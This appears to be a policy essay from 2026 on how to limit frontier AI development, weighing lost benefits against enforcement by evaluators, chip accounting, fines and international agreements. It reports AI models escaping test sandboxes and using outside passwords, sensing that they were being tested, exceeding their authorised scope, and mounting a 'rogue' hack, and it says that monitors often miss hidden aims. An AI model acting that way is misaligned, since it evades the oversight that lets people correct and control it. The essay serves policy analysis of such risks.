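The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that OpenAI now uses a significant amount of its frontier compute to find and fix flaws in open-source software, free of charge. One search of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, cost $1.2 million and produced patches for 948 potential flaws. That is less than $1,300 per potential flaw, though some may turn out to be harmless.

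Exempting the use of an existing model to write patches is fairly safe, but exempting training is much riskier. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model, released on 5 November, that the company trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws within bounds that researchers set. If a company could train any model it described as defensive, it could build one that was better at hacking while everyone else waited. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting defensive use automatically and requiring separate permission for defensive training.

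### Restrict dangerous abilities to vetted users

A company can also release a new model to everyone but keep its most dangerous abilities for users it has vetted. Anthropic has done this since June 2026 with its paired Fable and Mythos models. Small AI systems called classifiers screen requests to Fable, and an older model answers any they flag. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, and most biology research. Anthropic reserves Mythos for vetted organisations in these fields.

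OpenAI handled GPT-6 Astra similarly. It paused the model a month before its September release because the model had triggered safety protocols (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but OpenAI gives security professionals fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

Vetted users have gained a lot from early access. About 150 organisations received an early version of Mythos in April, and by June they had reported more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems, according to Jacobs in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. Most other users lose little, since safeguards are triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that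 people who complain about those sessions should compare Fable with the older model, which they would otherwise have had all the time, because Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos.

That argument is good for the average user but weak for a biologist, who might trigger the safeguards all day. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question until Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules in August, which cut these blocks by about 85 per cent. But questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the older model, so Fable remained unavailable for some drug development, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. These subjects are hard to divide into safe and dangerous parts. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against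 it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from snake venom. The safeguards therefore restrict medical research more than almost any other use of the model, unless the researcher's employer passes the vetting.

Vetting can also leave defenders with too little help from AI models. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives OpenAI's figures, which TechRadar couldn't verify, for how often its models complied with a set of typical requests from security workers. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5 per cent, or 2.0 per cent for members of Daybreak's lower tier. A specialised model in the upper tier complied with 95 per cent. Some researchers complain that the lower tier leaves them worse equipped than attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

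Checking users does nothing about what a model does on its own initiative. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 tests in which Mythos 5.2 worked inside a deliberately weak sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), and most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. The model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of the tests, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. This large drop is less reassuring because, according to Help Net Security, the new model suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. Restricted release therefore protects benefits well when the danger is misuse, but it comes too late if people lose control of the model before release.

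### Build narrow or non-autonomous systems

Anthony Aguirre would avoid that danger by changing what developers build. In *Keep the Future Human*, he attributes the danger to systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, and he calls AI without that combination "tool AI". AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is an example. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, and improving it does little to help anyone build a system that could run a laboratory by itself.

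The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio would build AI with general abilities but no autonomy. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues describe a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One produces theories that could explain the data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other answers questions by weighing those theories. If asked whether a molecule would damage the liver, it might give a probability of 12 per cent and its reasons. It would have no goals and take no actions. Bengio and his colleagues would also use it to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of serious harm, and a program would block the action if the estimate was too high.

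Keeping a Scientist AI non-autonomous depends on its users. A programmer could write a short loop that asks it for the best next step towards some goal, carries out that step, and asks again. The result would be an agent, possibly a very capable one. A large Scientist AI would also exceed a limit on training compute, so a government that wanted such a system would have to exempt it and find a way to confirm that it had no goals.

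Agents are also useful in the fields where supporters of tool AI want progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes a test in which Mythos 5 designed proteins that might work as drugs. Without human help, it chose where on the target the protein should bind, ran specialised design programs, and fixed its own errors. It produced strong candidates for nine of 14 targets, and Anthropic's experts judge that it made parts of the process ten times faster. These are the company's claims about its own product, and researchers are still studying the candidates. But the specialised programs did part of the work, and people can run those too, so a ban on more capable agents would slow this research without ending it.

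### Speed up protective technologies

In 2002, Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them, since the order in which technologies arrive can matter as much as whether they arrive. For AI, this could mean funding better ventilation and air filters against engineered diseases, or software that engineers can mathematically prove is secure. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 combines duties for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand biological attacks and cyberattacks.

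OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, adapted from a lecture that gave the speaker's personal views, mentions a series of disclosures in software security that some call "Black October". Frontier AI systems had found critical flaws in core internet infrastructure, and defenders were racing to fix them. The lecturer expects every new ability with both good and bad uses to start a similar race.

A limit on training can give defenders time to fix their systems before attackers can exploit them. Suppose criminals will have a model that can find a certain kind of flaw in nine months, but hospitals need 14 months to fix their systems. Attackers would have the advantage for five months. A limit that delayed the criminals' model by six months would close that gap, provided that the model's developer obeyed it. Such fixes also make a limit easier to lift, because the next model can do less damage once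 they are in place.

However, few technologies are purely protective. An AI that finds software flaws for defenders also finds them for attackers, and a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is on every computer that hasn't installed it. Protective technologies also need funding. Amodei (2024), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, thought that market forces would deliver many of AI's benefits, though not all. The market might not deliver clean air in schools, because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it. Nobody has an equivalent of an air filter or software patch for a superintelligence that has escaped control. Differential development reduces that danger mainly by speeding up alignment research.

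### What slow adoption suggests

How much a limit reduces AI's benefits depends on what is already holding them back. If the main obstacle is slow adoption, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the economic effects, a year without better models reduces the benefits only a little.

Surveys of companies mostly support this view. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent, even though models improved greatly over that year. According to US Census figures cited by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, the share of American companies using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. At that rate, reaching half of companies would take almost five more years.

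MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching increase in downloads. The extra coding gave the public little more software that it wanted to use. People still had to check the code, decide what was worth finishing, and find users who needed it.

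This evidence is weaker if companies are adopting AI slowly because it isn't yet good enough, which may be the case. If an agent gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 36 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time. A company might reasonably refuse to reorganise around the first agent but quickly adopt the second. Surveys can't separate this explanation from ordinary inertia, so they don't prove that better models would bring little benefit.

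### Results that needed better models

Mathematics is the clearest case of benefits that came only with greater capability. OpenAI's breakthroughs there followed its move to a stronger model. In November 2025 the company had expected less, forecasting that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. A strict limit imposed that month would probably have postponed most of the results below.

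| Result from 2026 | Verification |
|---|---|
| Reported proof of the Riemann hypothesis, by Claude and Levent Alpoge | A version exists that a computer can check |
| 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October | Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step; OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors |
| Conversion of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into checkable form in 30 hours | Anthropic's account; mathematicians accepted the original proof in the 1990s |
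| Solutions to two open problems about black holes | Anthropic's account |

A computer check is strong evidence, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. The physics results lack even a computer check. In one of them, Fable 5.2 finished a calculation from 2003 that had been too laborious for people to complete. A better model helps with work like this because only the thinking was missing.

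Unlike researchers in most fields, mathematicians don't have to recruit patients, build factories or wait for regulators, so mathematics may be where a limit on AI delays progress most. That delay would do relatively little harm, since hardly anyone suffers when a theorem is proved a year late.

### A new drug under a one-year limit

Medicine is the harder test of whether benefits can be kept. Suppose a company starts looking for a new drug on the day a one-year limit on frontier training begins, and can keep using existing models. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010) provides the estimates for the early stages, and a 2021 analysis by BIO, an American industry group, provides those for trials and approval. AI may already have shortened some of the early work.

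| Stage | Estimated length | What the limit would delay |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a molecule that acts on the target | 1 year | Faster searching with a better model |
| Improving the molecule | 3.5 years | Faster design with a better model |
| Tests in laboratories and animals | 1 year | Little, though a better model might predict some results |
| Three phases of trials in people | 9.2 years | Little directly, since patients must take the drug and doctors must observe them |
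| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Almost nothing |

Of these 16 years, only the first four and a half consist mainly of design work. Suppose the limit keeps back a model that would have been available on the first day and would have done a share a of that work k times as fast as existing models. The company works at the old speed for a year before it gets the better model, so the limit delays the drug by:

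Delay in years = a × (1 − 1/k)

If the better model would have doubled the speed of half the work, the delay is three months. If it would have made that half ten times faster, the delay is still less than six months, because the chemists' experiments take as long as before. These numbers are illustrative, but the delay can't exceed one year as long as the better model arrives when the limit ends. Even a three-month delay would mean 5,000 more deaths if the drug would save 20,000 lives a year.

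A limit would barely delay a drug that was already in trials when it began. Insilico Medicine, a company that uses AI to find drugs, took about 18 months to identify a target and design a treatment for a lung disease, and announced its candidate in early 2021. In late 2024, it reported the first sign that the drug helped patients. A better language model in 2022 could have done little to bring that date forward.

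A better model might also raise the share of drugs that succeed. In BIO's analysis, only about 8 per cent of the drugs that entered trials reached the market. Suppose a new model could choose candidates well enough to raise that to 12 per cent. For every 100 drugs that entered trials a year too early to benefit from it, four fewer would eventually succeed than if it had been available, and patients would notice the loss only about a decade later. Better drugs can also have shorter trials, because researchers typically need only a quarter as many patients to detect an effect that is twice as large.

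The limit would do the most harm where nobody yet understands the disease. If finding the cause took a more capable model, every later stage would start a year late. Some evidence suggests that capability matters here. The Decoder reports that in blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of weaker models about 80 per cent of the time, and that an independent study supported one of Mythos 5's ideas. But scientists' preferences are weak evidence that an idea will lead to a treatment.

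Governments could make up for much of the delay by shortening the slow stages. In 2020, companies took less than a year to get from the coronavirus's genetic sequence to an authorised vaccine, largely because they ran stages in parallel and governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Few drugs could move that fast. But if a government imposed a one-year limit and also cut six months from the trial process, this drug would, on the three-month estimate, reach patients three months earlier than with neither change.

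## Whether competing companies and countries would keep a limit

Estimates of what a limit would cost assume that developers obey it. If only one developer obeys, it falls behind its rivals and the public is little safer. How long a limit lasts therefore depends on what each company and country expects the others to do.

### Why each company is tempted to race

Suppose two companies each choose between keeping to a limit and racing past it. The points in the table are invented and combine a company's profit with its share of the harm if something goes wrong.

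| | B keeps the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
| A races | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

Both companies would rather keep the limit and get 8 points each than race and get 4 each. But A does better by racing whatever B does, getting 10 instead of 8 if B keeps the limit and 4 instead of 2 if B races. B has the same incentive, so both race and get 4 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

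Inspections and penalties can change the best choice. If inspectors catch a racing company with probability q, and it then loses F points, keeping the limit is the better choice when

q × F > 2

If inspectors catch half of all breaches, any penalty above 4 points deters cheating. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty must exceed 20 points, twice the most a company can win. A penalty of 3 points is enough when inspectors catch nine breaches in ten, but 15 points is too little when they catch one in ten.

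Companies can also punish each other for breaking a limit, because they choose whether to keep it with every generation of models. If one company cheats, the other can go back to racing once it finds out, so the cheater gains 2 points in the first round and loses 4 in every later one. On these numbers, cheating doesn't pay if the chance of another round is always at least one in three. If a breach goes unnoticed for three rounds, that chance has to be at least 69 per cent. Recursive self-improvement makes this kind of cooperation much harder, because the threat of later punishment won't deter a company that expects the winner of the next round to gain a permanent lead.

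The problem changes if a company fears an accident so much that racing against a restrained rival is worth, say, 7 points to it instead of 10. It then prefers to keep the limit if its rival does, and would race only for fear of being left behind. It should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that the rival will too, so good evidence of the rival's restraint could be enough, without any penalty for racing. Altman and Brockman describe OpenAI's position in similar terms, writing that they increasingly make important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories have comparable standards.

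Amodei thinks competition can also reward caution, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do. In the table, a reward of more than 2 points for keeping the limit would end the dilemma. A reward that large is plausible for a practice that requires little sacrifice, such as publishing test results, but much less so for giving up months of progress. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to compete on speed as well as caution.

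### What companies did in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI promised in September to slow or stop work whenever it found that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. It had already announced a first pause in some of its training on 18 August, and its *Path to Astra* dealt with the restart of its largest planned training run ten days later. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that another pause ended on 1 October, so that pause began around 20 September. The Wall Street Journal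 reported on 28 September that OpenAI was also shelving a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

| Dates in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | What it did or found |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Strengthened its research environments and extended monitoring |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check safeguards |
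| About 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Barred internet access and fixed flaws that its own agents had found |
| From late September | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | The model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests |

OpenAI acknowledged that its August pause did not halt all research. Its rivals did not pause their launches in September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first, the day before OpenAI resumed training. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber and Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

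These pauses show that a company will accept some disadvantage for days or weeks, at least after something has gone wrong in its own systems. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it had done enough to restart. No company has yet let a rival pull ahead while it held back for a year or two, the length of time Amodei thinks could matter. Written pledges have also been a poor guide to behaviour, since Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run nine months after removing its promise to pause.

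### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's first answer to this lack of trust was to let in embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

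Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can insist on narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

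OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company's promise of "deep access", including access to some unreleased models, source code and training data. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the work but says the assessors get far less access than employees. Apollo has a team of six for four months, and Transluce's first engagement lasts six weeks. The assessors can't read the company's internal chat and may talk only to certain staff. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, but its first assessment covers one large training run. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

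Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. They are not neutral, but the published terms support their criticism. The most serious gap for enforcing a limit is that none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. For example, studying whether a model might deceive its developers does not show whether the company waited 14 days before using it. METR is better placed to check this kind of compliance at Anthropic.

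Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that METR's team is large enough. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, noting that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. He is probably right about a full audit, but checking a simple rule such as a waiting period takes fewer people.

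Evaluators also need to return after their first visit. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified the repairs.

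Financial ties between laboratories and their evaluators are another problem. Anthropic pays the consulting company Accenture directly to evaluate it, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business. That seems a sensible minimum, since an evaluator who publishes bad news could otherwise lose far more than the evaluation contract.

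### Testing models and counting chips

A capability limit also requires outsiders to test the models. Rivals can do some of this testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer of 2025 when they ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that set up a government review of frontier models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, according to Fortune (2026). But the review is voluntary (PPC Land, 2026), and a test just before release comes too late to enforce a limit on training or internal use.

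For limits on training compute, inspectors can start with the chips. If they know how many chips a company has, they can calculate the most training it could have done:

Training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × seconds × share of full speed achieved

Nvidia's H100 chips are each rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and large training runs might achieve 40 per cent of that speed. A data centre with 100,000 of these chips would then need about 290 days to perform 10²⁷ operations, roughly what the leading models use, and 29 days to perform 10²⁶. An inspector who visited every month could therefore be confident that the site hadn't completed a run of 10²⁷ operations since the last visit.

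The calculation gives only a maximum, since the chips might have spent the whole month serving customers. Inspectors would need the company's records of its computing jobs to find out what the chips actually did, and embedded evaluators could help interpret those records. Governments would also have to know where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, one of three American bills on chips that Amodei supports, would require a way to confirm the location of exported chips.

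### Penalties for breaking a limit

A company that broke the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would risk only its reputation. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. Mint reports that it relies on self-regulation, with four layers of oversight, and that Trump called it "morally binding". The risk to reputation has had some effect, since OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its four assessors, but it is a weak deterrent if racing would win a company a lasting lead.

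State laws go further. Amodei's June policy essay notes that California and New York require frontier developers to publish a safety framework and their test results, although New York's law takes effect only in January 2027. California also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. But the companies write these frameworks and may revise them. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy the Californian law and kept its main safety policy separate. Illinois's audit law could also help, because a good audit raises the chance of detection, which matters as much in the payoff table as the size of the fine.

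The European Union has much larger fines. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, but it does not cap how capable the models may become or how fast they may improve. The EU therefore could not punish a company simply for racing to build more capable models.

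California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is asking a court to police development directly. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about this. His office called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit rests on the state's ban on unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the public. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

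Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that Bonta is demanding civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, monitoring systems and secure testing environments. He says OpenAI lost control of its models in 80 incidents. If a court counted each as one violation, the penalty would be only $200,000. He also wants OpenAI to give up the profits from its risky practices, which could cost it far more. A victory would show that a state can punish careless testing before a model reaches the public, but the order would bind only one company, and only after an attack had happened.

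### Competition law

Even companies that want to restrain themselves may not be legally free to do it together. Under American competition law, an agreement between rivals to hold back their products is a serious offence. Prosecutors can bring criminal charges, and customers can sue for three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned its members from competing on price because such competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument.

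Each company may slow down on its own, and companies can publish safety research and lobby together for a law. A private agreement to wait 60 days before using a new model, or to stay above a certain perplexity, would be much riskier under antitrust law, and informal encouragement from the White House wouldn't make it legal. Congress could pass the exemption Amodei has asked for. It should be narrow, because executives who meet to discuss the pace of research could also discuss prices. A law that imposed the limit on everyone would be simpler, since the companies wouldn't need an agreement.

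### Whether a slowdown would help China

Countries face much the same choice as the two companies, but no court can fine a government that cheats. The usual objection is that if American companies slow down, China will take the lead. Amodei accepts part of it, and one reason he rejects a full pause is that he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

How much the United States can slow down without falling behind depends on its lead, which Amodei thinks is rarely more than a year. Mowshowitz believes the lead is larger than Amodei says, particularly in the ability to keep advancing the frontier. If the lead were nine months, and American companies worked at half speed for a year while Chinese companies kept their present pace, it would shrink to three months.

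But Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have less capable American models to learn from. One way to learn from a rival's model is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the rival model's answers. OpenAI reported in September that it had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. If slower American progress reduced Chinese progress by a quarter, the lead in the example would shrink only to six months, not to three.

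I find this reply only partly convincing. Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already available until their own were as good, so much of the slowdown in China might come after the lead had narrowed. The effect also depends on the kind of limit. Outsiders can't distil a model that its developer uses only internally, so delaying public release would reduce copying even if American research continued at full speed.

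Export controls are a more direct way to preserve the lead. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). His company benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, but his point is sound, because a shortage of chips restricts both the training of large models and the experiments that lead to better ones. But the controls could make an agreement harder to reach, since Beijing may not want to admit inspectors from a country trying to hold it back.

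Another worry is that Chinese companies would ignore safety even if their government signed an agreement. In December 2025, DeepSeek released its v3.2 model, including the weights, without mentioning any pre-release safety testing in the accompanying documentation. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* calls this extremely irresponsible if the company skipped the tests, though it may have run them without publishing the results. The article says this behaviour strengthens the case for American companies to race, but also makes an international agreement more urgent.

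If the Chinese government feared losing control of AI, it would, like the frightened company, hold back when it had good evidence that its rival would too. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks on AI, but neither step limits AI development. In August the Institute for Progress had recommended that Washington use its talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. Engineers from both countries could start working on verification before their leaders agreed on any limit, and a limit would be much easier to negotiate if each side already knew how to check the other's compliance.

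### Britain's proposal for the G20

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he would seek a G20 accord on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the letter's warning that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

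10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four parts of the proposed agreement, which Burnham calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public, for example in science and medicine.

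The outline doesn't limit AI development yet. It contains no threshold, waiting period or penalty, and G20 agreements aren't legally binding. But the G20 includes both the United States and China, and independent checks would give each country some of the evidence it needs before it can safely limit its own development.

The main problem is timing. The leaders won't meet until 27 and 28 November 2027, in Manchester, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026). A company that completes a new model every four months would finish about three before then, and Burnham concedes that the world can't wait that long. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards specify what an independent expert must be allowed to see, companies could adopt them before the Manchester summit.

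## Which principles should decide where a limit goes

A limit has to be chosen before inspectors can enforce it. People who agree that AI is dangerous still disagree about where to set the limit because they start from different principles. A hypothetical case makes these differences easier to see.

A company wants to start training a new frontier model in January. Its current model has a log-perplexity of about 0.75, and the company expects the new one to reach 0.68. Earlier improvements of that size brought abilities nobody had predicted. When researchers planted hidden aims in the current model, the company's best monitor detected nine out of ten. In a larger experimental model it detected only four out of ten, and no better monitor exists. The company believes the new model would help chemists design medicines faster.

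### Eight principles

Many people begin with continued human control, the principle that people should be able to direct, correct and shut down AI systems in practice as well as on paper. An early version appears in the Asilomar AI Principles, under which people should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI. AI researchers and others adopted the 23 principles at a Future of Life Institute conference in January 2017, and each had the support of at least 90 per cent of participants.

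Two other principles concern limits more directly. Under "capability caution", people should avoid strong assumptions about how capable AI could become, since experts don't agree. This is advice about forecasting and sets no cap, but it is a reason not to plan on AI levelling off by itself. The other principle requires developers to apply "strict safety and control measures" to systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number. The participants didn't define "strict", so almost any company could claim to comply.

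Altman and Brockman also start from human control. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, because people who keep control can still correct their other mistakes. But people already delegate many decisions that machines make better, as when anti-lock brakes act without the driver's approval. The principle therefore can't forbid all delegation, and by itself it doesn't specify which delegation goes too far. It also doesn't specify which people should be in control, so control by a few executives would satisfy it.

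The precautionary principle is meant for cases where we don't know how much harm something will do. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where damage might be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. This makes sense because it may be impossible to prove that an irreversible harm will happen until it does. Stronger versions of the principle forbid an activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that these versions contradict themselves, because forbidding something can also cause serious harm. For example, if a new drug is banned, patients it would have saved may die. The Rio version avoids this contradiction but gives little guidance on how much to do.

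Proportionality is the principle that a restriction should be no heavier than the danger justifies. It grew out of German administrative law, and European courts now apply it by asking in turn whether a measure helps, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the burden is excessive for what it achieves. The principle stops governments from giving up large benefits to avoid small dangers, but it requires some estimate of the danger.

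Engineers have made such estimates for nuclear reactors since the 1970s. They divide a possible meltdown into smaller failures, such as a stuck valve or a pump that doesn't start, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the results. This works because they can list the failures in advance, which nobody can do for a model with unknown abilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on the best method for AI, although companies following the EU's code of practice are supposed to use "state of the art" methods. The most promising methods map how a known threat would unfold, such as a cyberattack in which each step depends on the one before. They would help the company with hacking, but not with an ability nobody has thought of.

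The burden of proof could instead fall on the developer, who would have to show that a system is safe enough before going ahead. American law put this burden on drug makers in 1938, after a medicine dissolved in a poisonous liquid killed more than 100 people. The Beijing scientists wanted a similar rule for AI. The developer knows most about the model and profits from it, so it is fair for the developer to pay for the evidence. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues for requiring guarantees before training begins, partly because thieves could steal a dangerous model that its developer never meant to release. As with the red lines, though, the burden amounts to a ban unless regulators accept evidence from models that already exist.

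A further principle, to prefer reversible steps, comes from Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that people can easily correct. Being able to undo a step has option value, so if two plans are otherwise about equally good, people should choose the one they can undo. The company could train the model in stages, keep the weights on computers with no internet connection, and delete them if something looked wrong. But a series of reversible steps can still have an irreversible result. Even if the company deletes the model, its researchers will remember how they made it, and some of them will move to rivals.

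A clear line lets everyone know in advance what the rule forbids, and afterwards whether someone broke it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that countries could more easily agree to use no nuclear weapons than to use only small ones, because they would never agree on what "small" meant. In *AI Needs a Ten Commandments*, Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that rules become negotiable unless they are crystal clear. He wants a list that everyone can remember, with entries such as "do not deceive" and "do not cause harm". These entries are short but not clear, since a model that helps one shop win customers from another also causes a kind of harm.

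Anthropic tried to set a more exact limit in a draft bill for Congress. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These thresholds are easy to apply after an accident, but before training, officials would have to forecast the harm, and the limit would be only as clear as their forecast. A limit based on something officials can measure directly, such as a perplexity score, would be clearer, but it would forbid some harmless models just beyond it and permit some dangerous ones just short of it.

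Regular revision means reviewing a limit on a fixed schedule, or whenever important evidence arrives. OpenAI's leaders include it in their plan, which loosens limits as safeguards improve. Without revision, an early mistake could last for decades. But companies that expect a limit to move have a reason to spend money on moving it, and those near the limit will all want to move it in the same direction.

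Legitimate authority concerns who chooses the limit. People who live with a risk should have a say in it, through institutions that answer to them. No expert can determine how much danger is worth accepting for a faster cure, because that depends on what people value. The participants at Asilomar came close to this principle when they agreed that superintelligence should benefit all humanity and not one state or organisation. However, an elected government answers only to its own citizens, and an escaped system could harm people in other countries, who had no vote.

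### What the principles imply for the company

| Principle | May the company start training in January? |
|---|---|
| Human control | No, because people couldn't tell when to correct the model |
| Precaution | Not without strong safeguards, because the harm could be irreversible |
| Proportionality | Perhaps, if strict isolation would remove most of the danger |
| Burden of proof | No, because the company has no convincing evidence |
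| Reversible steps | Only in stages, with tests between them |
| Clear line | It depends on the line, and nobody has drawn one |
| Regular revision | If the answer is no, someone should ask again when monitors improve |
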